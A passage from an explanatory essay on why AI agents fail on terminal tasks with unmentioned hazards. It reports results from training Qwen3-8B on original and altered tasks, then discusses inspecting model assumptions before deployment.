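The terminal results also show that models can fail to account for hazards covered in their training. Any of these models could explain what a read-only folder is, yet they failed much more often when the instructions didn't mention changes of this kind than when they did. A hazard that appears in a model's training but not in its current plan can do as much damage as one absent from both. It is easier to correct, since adding one sentence to the instructions may be enough, but someone has to know which hazard to mention.

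Training can reduce the problem. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on different sets of terminal tasks and then tested it on new ones:

| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| The same tasks in original and altered forms | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

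In the last version, the agent labelled every action as carrying out its plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Ordinary training improved performance on both kinds of task, but the model's success rate on the altered tasks was still only about a fifth of its rate on the originals. Training on altered tasks raised that ratio to about a half, and adding the labels raised it to nearly three-fifths. A different training method used only ordinary tasks and still achieved a 26.3 per cent success rate on the altered ones, so training on altered tasks is not the only way to improve performance on them.

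The same system produced the alterations for training and for testing, so these gains may not carry over to other kinds of surprise. On a harder set of tasks, the success rate on the altered versions rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

Each reading seems right about a different stage of a task. Pretraining has made the best models very good at working out new rules once they know they need to. The evidence that models fail to question old assumptions comes from ones that are now out of date, and repeating the terminal study with GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would show how much of that weakness remains. A model's assumptions are hard to inspect however well it scores. Designers could use a system like AGNI to look for them before deployment, but it would miss any assumption that the analysing model shares with the agent.
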